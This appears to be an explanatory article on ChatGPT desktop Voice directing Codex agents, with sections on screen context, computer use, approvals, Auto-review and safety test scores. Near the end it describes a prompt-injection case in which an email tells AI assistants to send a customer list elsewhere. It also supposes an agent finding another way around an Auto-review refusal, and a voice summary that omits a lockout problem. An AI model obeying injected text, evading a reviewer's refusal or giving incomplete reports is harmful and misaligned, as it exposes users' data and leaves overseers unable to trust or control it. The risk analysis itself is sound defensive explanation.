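By early May 2026, two months before GPT-Live came out, OpenAI's open-source code for Codex included a voice feature that could hand requests to the agent. A change to that code added the conversation transcript to each request to give the agent more context. OpenAI hasn't confirmed that the current app still works this way, but if it does, Codex gets both an explicit request and the discussion that led to it, which is more than GPT-Live's notice gives an outside developer.

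### Better reasoning, but from secondhand information

The main advantage of delegation is that OpenAI can improve the reasoning without retraining the voice model. At launch, OpenAI promised to keep updating the background model, and it updated the model in September. Developers can also choose a background model to suit the job. OpenAI suggests the inexpensive GPT-6 Luna for routine work such as scheduling, and GPT-6 Astra for complex customer problems.

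With delegation, the model that acts isn't the one that heard the user. Delegation doesn't automatically send the audio to the backend, so the backend usually works from a transcript. This brings back a weakness of the original three-model chain. GPT-Live may detect from the user's voice that they are joking or unsure, but the backend can't detect this unless the text conveys it. A transcription error could also leave the two models with different versions of the same request.

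Some tasks depend on the sound itself, and OpenAI's guide gives the example of a phone agent that has to recognize a voicemail beep. GPT-Live receives the audio, but the backend doesn't. OpenAI suggests running a second audio model alongside GPT-Live for part of the call, which adds expense and another set of results to reconcile. Images have to go to the backend, which returns a description, because the voice model in the developer version can't take them in directly.

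Errors can also arise when GPT-Live rephrases what Codex returns, which might include an exact setting name, a number and a file path. For the upload question this matters little, since the user can check the file and ask again. The risk is greater when the backend can send a message or change a booking, because it may act on a misunderstanding before the user hears anything that would reveal it.

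## Directing several agents in one conversation

In one of OpenAI's demonstration videos, a developer gives ChatGPT a single spoken instruction, and ChatGPT opens a new coding thread, submits a pull request and finds the root cause of a bug, according to *OpenAI桌面端ChatGPT上线语音交互功能* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. A pull request is a proposal to change a project's shared code. Other developers can review and test the changes before anyone accepts them, so submitting a pull request doesn't by itself alter the product that customers use.

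### The coding demonstration, sentence by sentence

IT之家 doesn't quote the instruction or describe the developer's screen, and leaves open whether the pull request fixed the same bug or belonged to other work. With the functions that OpenAI documents, a similar job on a website that wrongly signs people out after an hour could go like this:

| The developer says | What happens to the thread | What the developer sees | What the developer hears |
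|---|---|---|---|
| "Start a Codex task to find out why people get signed out after an hour." | ChatGPT starts a new thread | A new task and its progress | A short confirmation |
| "What has it found?" | ChatGPT checks the thread | The agent's written findings | The likely cause, in a sentence or two |
| "Fix that, but don't make sessions last longer." | ChatGPT redirects the thread | The changed lines of code | A confirmation, then word that the fix is ready |
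| "Open a pull request." | ChatGPT gives the thread another step | The pull request | Word that it is open |

All four sentences concern one thread, so the cause of the bug is already in the thread when the agent opens the pull request. The developer could also ask for everything at once, as in OpenAI's video. That is quicker, but the developer then can't rule out longer sessions before the agent writes the fix.

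Noqta's *OpenAI Brings ChatGPT Voice to the Desktop* (2026) relays a similar story from a user who described a bug aloud. The system found the matching report on GitHub, reproduced the bug, fixed it, added tests to catch it if it returned, and opened a pull request. Noqta doesn't name the user or say how long the work took, so the story is only weak evidence that the feature works this well outside OpenAI's own demonstrations.

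A live demonstration from late July is better documented. *How I AI*, from Lenny's Newsletter, reports that Nick Baumann, who works with developers at OpenAI, opened Voice with a hotkey during a podcast recording. He gave Codex three jobs to run at once, each in its own thread: booking a flight, filing his expenses and looking through his calendar. In the show notes, *ChatGPT Codex Voice + browser + Sites*, the host, Vo, instead lists a flight search, a hotel booking and an expense report, so it is unclear whether Baumann bought a ticket or only looked for one. The demonstration lasted just under seven minutes.

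Another OpenAI video shows two employees in a room giving different instructions to the same desktop session, according to VentureBeat's *Agentic coding goes hands-free as OpenAI brings GPT-Live's full duplex voice control* (2026). VentureBeat suggests this could lead to group coding parties. But OpenAI warns on its ChatGPT Voice help page that the Live option is designed mainly for one person and may respond when people are talking to each other. This matters more when ChatGPT can act on what it hears. If one colleague says to another, "We should just delete those tests", ChatGPT might take the remark as an instruction.

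### One conversation, many threads

A user can have only one voice conversation at a time, but that conversation can direct many threads, and a slow thread doesn't delay the others.

Jonathan Roomer, a developer quoted by Noqta, pointed out that Codex had to be able to "create, monitor and intervene in other threads" before voice was of much use. ChatGPT also has to work out which thread the user means. Staff at Every, a newsletter company, tried the feature and wrote that it can do this from what the user says, so the user doesn't have to open the thread or know its exact title.

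As with typed instructions, each thread can use only the tools and permissions it already has. In workplaces where an administrator controls access, employees need permission for both Voice and Work to use them together.

OpenAI's help page ties these permissions to "the selected experience", meaning Work or Codex, but doesn't cover what happens when a conversation in Work directs a thread in Codex. Vaughan's independent guide, *ChatGPT Voice Meets Codex*, explains that a coding task started by voice has the same restrictions and approval rules as a typed one. This fits OpenAI's description, and it would be strange if a user could get around a thread's limits by speaking from another conversation.

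Agents working on the same code can still interfere with each other. OpenAI offers three modes for a Codex thread. In Local mode, the agent works directly in the project's folder, so two threads could edit the same file at once. In Worktree mode, each thread has its own copy of the files, and its changes stay separate until someone combines them. In Cloud mode, the agent works on a remote computer. OpenAI's help pages on Voice don't mention which mode a thread gets when the user asks for it aloud, so a developer with several coding tasks should check the mode on the screen.

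### What changed between the test version and the launch

Shortly before GPT-Live came out, TestingCatalog, a site that reports on unreleased software features, found voice settings in the Codex app. According to its article *OpenAI prepares real-time voice mode for Pets in Codex*, users could set a hotkey and start a session by saying "Hey Chat". They could also choose an orb or an animated pet to represent the voice session on screen, though the orb didn't work yet. Another option attached every new voice session to one "durable orchestrator thread", from which the user could direct the other threads.

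The hotkey shipped, and the orb seems to have shipped too, since it appears in the newsletter's account of Baumann's demonstration. OpenAI's launch instructions tell users to click the Voice control or press their shortcut, and don't mention a wake phrase, so users still have to start a conversation by hand.

OpenAI shipped some form of the coordinating thread, since one conversation can direct the others, but the thread may not persist between conversations. According to OpenAI's guide, users should open a new chat and select Voice before sending the first message, which suggests that each conversation gets a new coordinating thread. If the thread persisted, a user could ask on Tuesday about "the migration" and the model could use Monday's conversation to identify which one. With a new thread, the model would have to find the task among the user's other threads. However, a new thread would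 carry over fewer outdated instructions and take longer to fill the voice model's context window.

### Progress reports and changes of plan

According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business* release notes, users can check progress and ask questions about agents with desktop Voice. They can use ordinary words, such as OpenAI's suggested request, "Show me the latest version and what still needs my input". When several agents are running, asking what needs input is more useful than asking for the latest version, because it separates the threads that are waiting for the user from those that can continue.

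It is less clear when ChatGPT speaks up without being asked. Vaughan (2026) writes in *Hands-Free Agent Orchestration* that GPT-Live interrupts the user over a failing test, a design question or an approval request. His other guide recommends telling it to report every two minutes and otherwise stay quiet. OpenAI's help pages describe neither behaviour. Both are plausible, since GPT-Live can receive updates from an agent silently and mention them later, but the voice model would have to keep track of the two minutes. A user away from the screen would be safer asking for updates than assuming that silence means nothing has gone wrong.

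When a user changes their mind, the agent can keep what it has done and change its next steps. In the sign-in example, the agent has already read the code when the developer tells it not to make sessions last longer. If it had also lengthened the sessions, it would need to reverse that change. "Undo the longer sessions and fix the renewal instead" would make this clearer than "Don't make sessions last longer."

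Speech works better for corrections like these than for long specifications. Vaughan passes on advice to type detailed requirements and settings, where one wrong character can matter, and then use voice to steer the work. For example, the developer might paste an error message into the task and then talk about what to do with it.

### Projects with several folders

On the day it released desktop Voice, OpenAI also allowed a local project to include several related folders. This helps with spoken requests that involve more than one part of a product. For example, if a company keeps its website in one folder and its server code in another, a developer can include both in one project and ask whether a change to the server will break the sign-in page. The agent can read both folders to find out.

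The user chooses one of the folders as the primary folder. According to the update notes quoted by Hall, new chats start there, and the app uses it for Git, the system that records changes to code. The app also looks there for settings, skills (reusable instructions for particular jobs) and AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions for agents. An agent can still search, read and edit files in the secondary folders.

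If the server folder is primary and the agent edits both folders, a request to "open a pull request with the changes" might cover only the server code, at least when the folders are separate repositories. The agent could also miss a rule in the website's AGENTS.md, because the app doesn't look for that file automatically. A developer who is only listening might not notice either problem, and would have to check that the pull request contains the changes to both folders.

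### Directing the desktop from a phone

Remote lets a user do much of this away from the desk. The user pairs a phone with a Mac or Windows computer by scanning a QR code, and each phone needs a separate pairing with each computer. From the phone, the user can start or continue work on the computer, review progress and approve actions. When OpenAI released desktop Voice, iPhone users could also speak to it through Remote. For example, a developer on the way to a meeting could ask whether the tests had passed and tell the agent to start on the next problem.

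The work still happens on the computer, where the files, programs and terminal are, so the computer must stay awake and connected for local tasks. Codex Cloud tasks can continue while it is asleep. Desktop chats opened through Remote don't appear in the phone's ordinary chat history.

A user can ask ChatGPT Work by voice on the phone to prepare a document from connected apps, but that agent can't reach local files, so fixing code that exists only on a laptop requires Remote. According to OpenAI's launch notes, voice through Remote was available only on iOS. OpenAI's current help page mentions "paired remote access" without naming a phone operating system, so Android users can't tell from it whether they have the feature.

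### Three tasks and one listener

VentureBeat gives the example of a developer who is about to ship a new feature. In one request, the developer asks ChatGPT to investigate a sign-in bug, review a pull request that changes how the company's programs exchange data, and write missing unit tests (small automated checks on individual pieces of code). Suppose ChatGPT starts a thread for each task.

A few minutes later, the developer says "Leave the old login page alone", meaning that the agent fixing the bug should not change that page. But the sentence would also make sense as an instruction to the agent writing tests. If ChatGPT sends it to that agent instead, the agent fixing the bug could still change the page, and the page would have no tests that might reveal any damage.

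Sending an instruction to the wrong thread is harder to do by typing, because the user normally opens a thread before writing in it. With Voice, ChatGPT chooses the thread, and a reply such as "Okay, I'll leave it alone" doesn't show which one it chose. The developer can reduce the risk by naming the task, as in "In the sign-in task, leave the old login page alone", and by asking which thread received the instruction. Separate worktrees also keep a mistaken edit out of the other agents' files. OpenAI's launch notes and help pages give no figures for how often Voice picks the wrong thread.

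Suppose all three agents need the developer at once. The agent fixing the bug needs permission to sign everyone out to test its fix. The reviewer needs approval to post a comment about a problem it found, and the agent writing tests can't tell whether a failing test or the code is wrong. On a screen, the developer can see all three questions and start with the most urgent, but in a conversation they come one after another, and a quick "Yes, go ahead" could answer the wrong one. ChatGPT would do better to begin with "Three tasks need you" and name them before giving details.

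How many agents one person can direct depends on how often they need help and how long each answer takes. As an illustration, if each agent works for ten minutes and then needs two minutes of the developer's attention, three agents take up half of the developer's time and six take up all of it. Delays begin well before six, because questions don't arrive at even intervals. When three arrive together, the last agent waits four minutes before the developer turns to it. A user who plans to "make coffee or work on something else", as OpenAI puts it, therefore can't simply keep adding threads. Agents that ask fewer questions would raise the limit, but the developer would also have fewer chances to catch a mistake.

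Finally, the agent finishes its review and writes that 41 of 42 checks passed, but that the one failure would lock out customers with older accounts, so nobody should accept the pull request yet. GPT-Live tells the developer "The review is done, and almost everything passed". That is true, but it omits the lockout problem, which is the reason not to accept the pull request yet.

Some loss of detail is unavoidable in speech. At about 150 words a minute, a 900-word review would take six minutes to read aloud, and a listener can't skim it or glance back. The agent has already condensed its work into a report, and the voice model condenses that report further, so someone who hears only the spoken version can't tell what is missing.

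The developer is more likely to hear about the locked-out customers by asking a pointed question, such as "Is there any reason not to accept this?", than by asking "How did the review go?" The developer should still read the written review before accepting the pull request, and colleagues may catch the problem if the company requires their approval too. An expense report or hotel booking may not get a second check, so a user who relies on the spoken summary could learn of a mistake only after the agent has submitted the form.

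## Letting ChatGPT see the screen and operate programs

Suppose a Mac user has a budget open in Numbers, Apple's spreadsheet program, and says to ChatGPT, "Take a look at this. Which categories are over budget?" After the answer, the user adds, "Make those rows red." ChatGPT only has to see the window to answer the question. Coloring the rows requires a separate feature called computer use, which lets an agent click in the program.

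ChatGPT can see some programs that it can't operate. If the front window is a terminal showing an error, ChatGPT can read the message. But according to OpenAI's guide for Codex users, *Computer Use*, as it stood in May 2026, agents can't operate terminal programs by clicking and typing, because they could get around Codex's security rules that way. Codex would have to fix the problem with its own commands, under its usual restrictions.

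### What an Appshot contains

When a user says "Take a look at this," ChatGPT takes an Appshot, which contains a picture of the window and any text that the program makes available through the Mac's accessibility interface. Screen readers use the same interface.

The text can include parts of the document that are off the screen. If the budget has 60 rows and the window shows 25, ChatGPT may still find an overspend in row 40. In *Codex Appshots*, Vaughan (2026) makes the same point about errors. A terminal may show only part of a stack trace (the list of function calls that led to an error), while the text also includes the lines that have scrolled out of view. ChatGPT still needs the picture for charts, colors and layout.

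How much text ChatGPT gets depends on the program. It sometimes gets only the picture from Google Docs and Gmail, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI Appshots turn any Mac window into context for Codex*. iGeeksBlog's *OpenAI adds Appshots to Codex for Mac* also lists Google Sheets and Google Slides. If the budget were in Google Sheets, ChatGPT might name the over-budget categories from the 25 visible rows and miss any in the rows below. The user could catch this by asking what the last row says.

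The app asks Mac users to review the Screen context setting when they first set up Voice, and they can change it later under Settings > Voice. When the setting is off, they can still attach an Appshot manually by pressing both Command keys. A backend model probably reads the picture, as one does in the developer version of GPT-Live.

### A single picture instead of a live view

An Appshot shows the window at one moment. If the user then raises the travel budget from 3,000 to 4,000, ChatGPT still has the old figure until the user shares the window again. Appshots are also a poor way to show a fault that appears only briefly during an animation.

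Continuous screen sharing would handle both cases, but OpenAI still offers it only in Advanced Voice Mode on phones.

The Appshot protects privacy better because it captures only the frontmost window, so a private message open in another window stays out of the conversation. But the user has to make sure the right window is in front before saying "this".

### How an agent turns the rows red

In computer use, a model looks at the screen, chooses what to do, and looks again to see what happened. OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide for developers who build this into their own software, describes a loop. Applied to the budget, it would go roughly like this:

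1. The software gives the model the task and a picture of the Numbers window.
2. The model returns one or more actions, such as clicking the "Travel" row and opening the formatting panel.
3. The software carries out the actions in order.
4. It captures the window again and sends the new picture to the model.
5. The model chooses the next actions, and the loop continues until it asks for no more.

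Sending several actions at once saves time, but the model doesn't look at the screen between them. If the first click unexpectedly opens a dialog box, the next one may land in the wrong place.

On a Mac, the agent relies mainly on the accessibility tree, a nested list of the buttons, fields and text in a window, according to MacStories' *OpenAI’s New Codex App Has the Best ‘Computer Use’ Feature*, a hands-on review from April 2026. The agent can therefore look for a button by its label instead of estimating its position in a picture. The tree can be long and messy, and sometimes the right item is 20 levels down. The agent can also fall back on screenshots or AppleScript, Apple's language for automating programs.

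In 2024, the ChatGPT Mac app already used the accessibility interface to let users discuss text in other programs, according to BGR's *Having ChatGPT Talk To Me About Mac Apps*. Computer use grew out of Sky, a Mac automation app whose team joined OpenAI.

The MacStories reviewer asked Codex and a rival agent from Perplexity to play the latest album by a masked band from Quebec whose name he couldn't remember. Both worked out which band he meant, but only Codex pressed Play. Codex also gathered updates from three programs at once, using a separate cursor in each, while he answered email. He found it precise but slower than a person who knew the program well. These are one reviewer's impressions from his first day with the feature, and he typed his requests. OpenAI has since released models that it describes as better at computer use, including GPT-6.1 Sol in September, so the speed he saw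 is probably out of date.

### Desktop programs, the built-in browser and Chrome

OpenAI offers three plugins for operating programs and websites. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* gives an example of each:

| Plugin | What ChatGPT can operate | Example | Where the user manages access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | Desktop programs | Find over-budget categories in a Numbers spreadsheet | Settings > Computer use |
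| Browser | Websites in the ChatGPT app's own browser | Research a topic and compare sources | Settings > Browser |
| Chrome | Websites in the user's regular Chrome browser | Read a company dashboard that requires a login | Settings > Computer use, then "Manage" next to Chrome |

The Numbers budget needs the Computer plugin. For a budget in Google Sheets, Chrome would be more convenient, because the user is probably already signed in there. Being signed in is also a risk, because a website may treat the agent's clicks and submitted forms as the user's own. The built-in browser keeps the work separate from the user's regular Chrome tabs, but the user may have to sign in again.

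Some websites also offer "site tools", functions that ChatGPT can use in the built-in browser. According to OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app*, an arrow in the address bar turns blue while ChatGPT uses them. The user can select the arrow to see whether a tool only reads information or can also change it.

OpenAI recommends using a dedicated plugin, where one exists, rather than having ChatGPT click through a program to get data or do repeated jobs. A calendar plugin can request Thursday's meetings directly, whereas an agent using the calendar program has to find the right day on the screen. Computer use is most useful for programs without a plugin and for jobs that depend on how something looks, such as checking whether a button works.

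### What the user has to allow

Before both budget requests can work on a Mac, the user has to do the following:

1. Allow the ChatGPT app to use the microphone.
2. Turn on Screen context.
3. Grant the macOS permission for screen recording, so that the app can capture the window.
4. Grant the macOS Accessibility permission. For an Appshot, this lets the app read the window's text. For computer use, it lets the agent click and type.
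5. Install the Computer Use plugin and choose "Work locally" for the task.
6. Let ChatGPT use Numbers when it asks, either this time or always.

The macOS Accessibility permission covers both reading a program and operating it. Someone who wants ChatGPT to see windows but never click in them therefore has to rely on OpenAI's own controls, for instance by not installing the plugin.

If the user chooses "Always allow" for Numbers, ChatGPT won't ask again before using the program. The user can reverse this in the list of always-allowed apps. The permission doesn't cover everything an agent might do in the program, and ChatGPT may still ask before a sensitive action.

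From 3 September, an employer's administrators can allow or block particular Mac and Windows programs, set rules for websites, and restrict uploads and downloads, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026).

As of May, the agent couldn't sign in as an administrator or accept the computer's security and privacy prompts, whatever the user allowed. ChatGPT therefore can't grant itself the permissions in steps 3 and 4.

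Mac users can also let an agent operate programs after the screen locks, though this option is off by default. It is useful for someone directing the work from a phone, for example to get a budget finished before a meeting. The app briefly unlocks the Mac for the task and covers every display so nobody nearby can read them. If someone touches the keyboard or pointer, the app locks the Mac again.

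### Which Mac and Windows differences remain

OpenAI brought Appshots, previously limited to Macs, to Windows on 11 September. The spoken version still appears to be limited to Macs, because OpenAI's guide to Voice describes Screen context only for Macs.

| | macOS | Windows |
|---|---|---|
| Appshot by keyboard | Both Command keys, since 21 May | Both Alt keys, since 11 September |
| Appshot by voice | Yes, with Screen context | Not documented |
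| Computer use | Since April; can run in the background | Since 29 May; took over the desktop as of June |
| Computer History | Optional, since August | Not offered |

The difference in computer use between Mac and Windows matters most in daily work. On a Mac, the user can write an email while the agent colors the rows. Vaughan (2026) writes in *Codex Computer Use on Windows* that the agent needs the visible screen to itself on Windows, so the user can't do other work on the machine until the task ends. OpenAI's current guide doesn't cover this difference, and later versions may have removed it.

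If the limit remains, Voice is arguably more valuable on Windows than on a Mac, because the user can still speak to the agent while it occupies the pointer and keyboard. The user can also follow the task from a phone or, as Vaughan suggests, confine the agent to a virtual machine, a simulated second computer that runs in a window.

OpenAI initially withheld computer use on both systems from the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland. Its current guide doesn't mention this restriction, but it may still apply. Appshots were never restricted in this way, so at launch a user in London could show ChatGPT the budget but couldn't have it change the rows.

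### Finding yesterday's budget with Computer History

If the user has closed the budget and forgotten its name, an Appshot won't help, but Computer History might. This optional activity record on Macs is for requests such as "Find the planning document I was working on yesterday." It suits spoken requests because people tend to refer to things loosely when they talk, but ChatGPT can find only the activity it captured.

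Computer History records events, such as the user's interactions with a program, instead of taking screenshots. It leaves out sound and private browsing. OpenAI's *Chronicle* describes an earlier feature that took screenshots and extracted text from them. *Dear diary*, from the security company Kaspersky, attributes the change to the public reaction against Recall, a similar Microsoft feature.

The records still carry some risk. According to IT Brief New Zealand, the Mac keeps temporary event files for up to 48 hours, and the app turns them into plain-text memory files that stay on the Mac until the user deletes them. Computer History doesn't encrypt the memory files, so other programs under the same user account may be able to read them. Kaspersky also warns that family members or criminals could gain access to the records.

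The feature is off by default, and the user chooses which programs and websites to include. The user can also pause it, delete single entries, or clear the last ten minutes, hour or day. In company accounts, an administrator has to make it available first.

### Compared with the computer's own voice control

People could operate a computer by voice long before ChatGPT could operate one for them. macOS includes Voice Control, and Windows 11 includes Voice Access. In both, a basic command corresponds to a fixed action. Saying "Click Format" clicks the button with that name. "Show numbers" puts a number beside each clickable item, so the user can choose an item that has no clear name. A grid lets the user reach any other point on the screen.

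With these commands, the user would have to find the over-budget categories, select each row, open the formatting panel and pick a color. That might take a dozen commands, but the user decides each step and sees the result at once. With ChatGPT, the user only has to say "Make those rows red" and then check that it chose the right rows. This saves much more effort for someone who can't use a keyboard or mouse than for someone who could make the change with a few clicks.

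ChatGPT may also work better with badly labeled programs. Voice Control can't click an unlabeled paint-bucket button by name, so the user has to use numbers or the grid instead. ChatGPT can recognize the paint bucket from its picture.

The built-in tools are still better for small, exact actions, such as moving the cursor back one word. Once set up, they also work without an internet connection, and they don't count toward a ChatGPT plan's usage limits. Most importantly, they can handle the steps ChatGPT leaves to the user, who has to start Voice by hand and may need to approve some actions on the screen. A person who can't use their hands would need Voice Control, another assistive device or a helper for those steps.

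Screen context is especially helpful to such a user, who can say a sentence instead of pressing the two-key shortcut. On Windows, the user could change the Appshot shortcut to an ordinary key combination and have Voice Access press it. But if computer use still takes over the Windows desktop, clicks from Voice Access could interfere with the agent's.

ChatGPT and Voice Control can also interfere with each other when both are running, since both listen through the microphone. ChatGPT might respond to "Click Format", and Voice Control might act on part of a sentence meant for ChatGPT. The user can tell Voice Control to go to sleep during the conversation and wake it when they need an exact click, but ChatGPT will hear those commands too unless they mute its microphone.

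## What happens when an action needs approval or speech is misheard

Suppose a user who has connected a mail account says to ChatGPT, "Email Maria Keller and offer her 15% off if she renews by Friday." ChatGPT can write a draft at little risk, because the user can still change or delete it. Once the email is sent, the user can only send a correction, so ChatGPT may have to ask for approval before sending it.

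Whether the agent stops for approval depends on the mail plugin's settings and, at work, on the employer's. OpenAI's *Using Codex with your ChatGPT plan* states that a connected app's existing action controls and approval settings still apply when an agent uses the app through a plugin.

### Approving the email on a phone or in a browser

When an action needs approval on the web or on a phone, Voice asks the user to review it on the screen, and the user has to select a control to approve or decline it. OpenAI's help page on Voice says "spoken approval is not supported", so saying "Yes, send it" won't send an email.

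OpenAI doesn't give a reason for the rule, but it makes sense. The screen can show the exact recipient and wording. A tap is also harder to misinterpret than a spoken "yes", which might answer a different question or come from someone else in the room.

The rule is especially inconvenient in situations where voice is useful, such as driving. Users can keep talking to ChatGPT while their phone is locked or through Apple CarPlay. A driver might ask for the Keller email on the way to work, but OpenAI advises against interacting with the phone while the car is moving, so the approval would have to wait. If the driver ends the call first, a Work task can continue in text, and the approval request can presumably wait there too.

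### What is known about the desktop

It is less clear whether a spoken "yes" would send the email from the desktop app. OpenAI's help pages on Voice and on Work and Codex limit the rule about spoken approval to web and mobile, and neither gives one for the desktop. Its short guide to desktop Voice doesn't mention approvals.

Vaughan wrote a day after the release that GPT-Live "asks you verbally" when an action needs approval, but the app could ask aloud and still require a click. In Vaughan's sample conversation, ChatGPT reports two failing tests and offers to fix them, the developer says "Yes, fix them", and Codex does. The developer is giving an ordinary instruction, so the example doesn't show that a spoken answer can approve an action that the agent's permissions would otherwise block.

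OpenAI's technology would let an application take the user's approval from a button or from the transcript of the conversation. In the developer version, the backend needs consent before it can use some outside tools. It sends the developer's application an approval request with its own ID, and the application returns that ID with "true" or "false". A button can be tied to a specific request, but after a spoken "yes" the application first has to work out which request the user meant. OpenAI tells developers to keep enough of the conversation to interpret such short replies.

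A desktop user should therefore plan on needing the screen, or a paired phone, for anything that requires consent.

### Letting an automatic reviewer decide

A desktop user can also have a separate reviewer check some actions. OpenAI's *权限*, a guide to permissions, describes three modes for local actions such as editing files, running commands and using the internet:

| Mode | What the agent can do without asking | Who decides on the rest |
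|---|---|---|
| Ask for approval | Read and edit files in its workspace and run routine commands | The user |
| Approve for me | The same | The automatic reviewer |
| Full access | Edit any file on the computer and run commands with internet access | Nobody |

The settings list "Approve for me" as Auto-review. Before users can choose either this mode or Full access from the permissions menu, they have to enable that mode in the settings. Enabling a mode doesn't select it or change existing chats, so users are unlikely to switch by accident.

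Auto-review doesn't widen the sandbox, which limits the files and network resources the agent can reach. If, to write to Keller, the agent needs a price list from outside its workspace, it has to request access in either of the first two modes. With Auto-review, the request goes to the reviewer instead of the user. If the reviewer approves it, the agent continues; otherwise, the agent may try a safer approach or ask the user.

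Auto-review suits someone who has started a task by voice and left the desk. It may also make people more careful with the remaining prompts, since someone who has approved many harmless requests may stop reading them. But it covers only eligible actions and doesn't replace every approval prompt, so the email might still have to wait for the user. OpenAI also warns that the reviewer can make mistakes.

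Auto-review is better suited to catching dangerous actions than misunderstandings. The reviewer presumably works from the written record of the task. If that record contains "50% off", an email offering Keller 50% off matches the request, and the reviewer has no reason to stop it.

A refusal also works only if the agent complies with it. An agent looking for "a safer approach" could find another way to do what the reviewer had refused. OpenAI treats this as something to test, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on respecting Auto-review under the heading of obeying restrictions.

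People who want tighter control can make the sandbox read-only and have the agent ask for approval to do anything beyond reading. OpenAI recommends this combination to Codex users who relied on the "untrusted" approval policy, which current versions no longer support.

### When 15% becomes 50%

"Fifteen" and "fifty" are easy to confuse, and both make sense in an offer to a client, so this error is harder to catch than one that turns the sentence into nonsense. In its sample prompt for developers, OpenAI warns the backend model that transcripts can contain mistakes, unfinished phrases and later corrections, and instructs it to ask about unclear details instead of guessing. That would help if the transcript broke off before the number, but not if it contained a clear but wrong "50".

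According to OpenAI's help page, overlapping speech, background noise, the network connection and microphone settings can affect what ChatGPT hears. Voice may also detect the wrong language, but the user can set the right one manually.

ChatGPT can also misinterpret a request even when it hears every word correctly. Voice uses the time zone of the device or browser to interpret words such as "today" and "tomorrow". If the user has flown to Tokyo with a laptop still set to New York time, "renew by tomorrow" could give Keller the wrong deadline. OpenAI suggests stating the exact date.

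Having ChatGPT repeat the request may not catch the mistake. GPT-Live might recognize "fifteen" correctly while the transcript that the backend uses has "50". If GPT-Live then repeats "fifteen", the user hears the right figure while the draft contains the wrong one. Asking "What discount is in the draft?" is better than asking "Did you get that?" because the answer should come from the draft itself, but reading the draft on the screen is safer still.

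Saying "No, fifteen!" after the wrong offer has gone out won't bring it back. The agent could also send Keller a second copy if the mail service sends the message but its confirmation gets lost and the agent tries again. OpenAI tells developers to check whether an action has already happened before they retry it.

### When a colleague says "just send it"

If a colleague at the next desk says "Just send it" into a phone when ChatGPT has the draft ready, GPT-Live may treat the remark as addressed to it, as it sometimes did with background voices in Agora's noisy-room tests. Agora measured whether GPT-Live replied, not how often it would pass an overheard remark to an agent.

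On the web or a phone, the colleague's remark can't approve the email, because only the on-screen control can do that. But overheard speech could still trigger actions that don't need approval. If the colleague says "Make it twenty", ChatGPT might change the draft, since editing a draft is much less likely to need approval than sending one. The user would then have to notice the new figure before approving the email. In the desktop app's default mode, the agent can also edit files in its workspace without asking, so an overheard "delete that paragraph" could change a document immediately.

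OpenAI suggests using headphones, moving to a quieter place or, on an iPhone, turning on the Voice Isolation microphone mode. Users can also tell Live at the start, "Wait until I ask you to respond", though OpenAI warns that background speech or a long pause may still trigger a response. Muting the microphone is more reliable.

The help page doesn't list a setting for making ChatGPT respond to only one person's voice. Such a setting would prevent many of these mistakes, but it would require ChatGPT to recognize people by their voices, which raises privacy problems. OpenAI's testers examined speaker identification as one of the risks of GPT-Live.

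### Instructions from a web page or a recording

Unlike the colleague in the previous example, someone who uses a prompt injection is trying to influence the AI system. They place an instruction where the system will come across it and may treat it as coming from its user.

Suppose the agent reads earlier emails from Keller's company to get the tone right, and one of them contains an instruction for AI assistants to send the customer list to another address. The user didn't give this instruction and may never see it. The voice model may not receive it either, because the backend reads the emails. Whether the attack works therefore depends mostly on the backend model and on what the software around it allows.

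OpenAI uses both kinds of protection. Its *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (November 2025) lists safety training against prompt injections alongside sandboxing and configurable network access. The training should make the agent less likely to obey the injected text. If it obeys anyway, the sandbox can stop it from reading the customer list, and the network settings can stop it from sending the list out. These limits help less when the task requires both the list and the mail account.

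OpenAI has published related tests of the models that ChatGPT Voice has used as its backend. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), on the first of these models, covers whether the model asks the user for confirmation during computer use and whether it avoids accidentally destroying data. The card for GPT-6 Astra, one of the later backend models, has a section on prompt injection.

Requiring approval also protects the user because an unfamiliar address is easy to notice on a screen, but someone who only hears "Your email to Maria is ready" may miss it.

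An instruction can also arrive as sound, such as from a video or voicemail played near the microphone. This may be harder to defend against than an instruction in a web page, which the software can at least identify as coming from the page. A microphone picks up the user and the video together, so the voice model has to work out from the sound alone who is giving the instruction. Headphones keep the computer's own sound away from the microphone, but they don't help with a loudspeaker elsewhere in the room.

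### How OpenAI tested the voice models

Much of the GPT-Live system card, published on 8 July, is about a different kind of failure, in which the voice model gives a harmful answer. OpenAI built two sets of difficult prompts to test for this.

The production prompts came from real conversations that users had agreed to share. OpenAI checked permissions and deletion requests, filtered out ineligible recordings and reduced the personal information in the rest. It then transcribed the audio, generated the model's response and evaluated whether it was safe. OpenAI doesn't make clear whether the models received the original audio or only the transcript. If they received only the transcript, the test couldn't have revealed harm caused by mishearing.

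OpenAI generated the text of the synthetic prompts from its safety policies, aiming at rare situations and cases close to the limits of what the policies allow. It then converted the text to speech and played it to the models.

The table compares each new model with its predecessor. Higher scores are better, with 1.00 the best possible:

| Category | Production: Advanced Voice Mode → GPT-Live-1 | Production: mini versions | Synthetic: Advanced Voice Mode → GPT-Live-1 | Synthetic: mini versions |
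|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.96 → 0.97 | 0.97 → 0.95 | 0.76 → 0.97 | 0.85 → 0.95 |
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 → 0.97 | 0.60 → 0.94 | 0.63 → 0.97 | 0.63 → 0.97 |
| Mental health | 0.90 → 0.90 | 0.78 → 0.84 | 0.57 → 0.84 | 0.47 → 0.81 |
| Personal data | 0.96 → 0.96 | 0.95 → 0.95 | 0.90 → 0.97 | 0.79 → 0.97 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 → 0.82 | 0.78 → 0.78 | 0.72 → 0.91 | 0.72 → 0.89 |
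| Self-harm | 0.89 → 0.96 | 0.81 → 0.92 | 0.72 → 0.98 | 0.71 → 0.96 |
| Hate | Not tested | Not tested | 0.87 → 1.00 | 0.82 → 0.98 |
| Gore | Not tested | Not tested | 0.61 → 0.97 | 0.80 → 0.96 |

The new models did much better than Advanced Voice Mode on prompts about illicit behaviour. If the scores are the share of acceptable answers, as seems likely, GPT-Live-1 failed on 3% of the production prompts in that category and Advanced Voice Mode failed on 26%.

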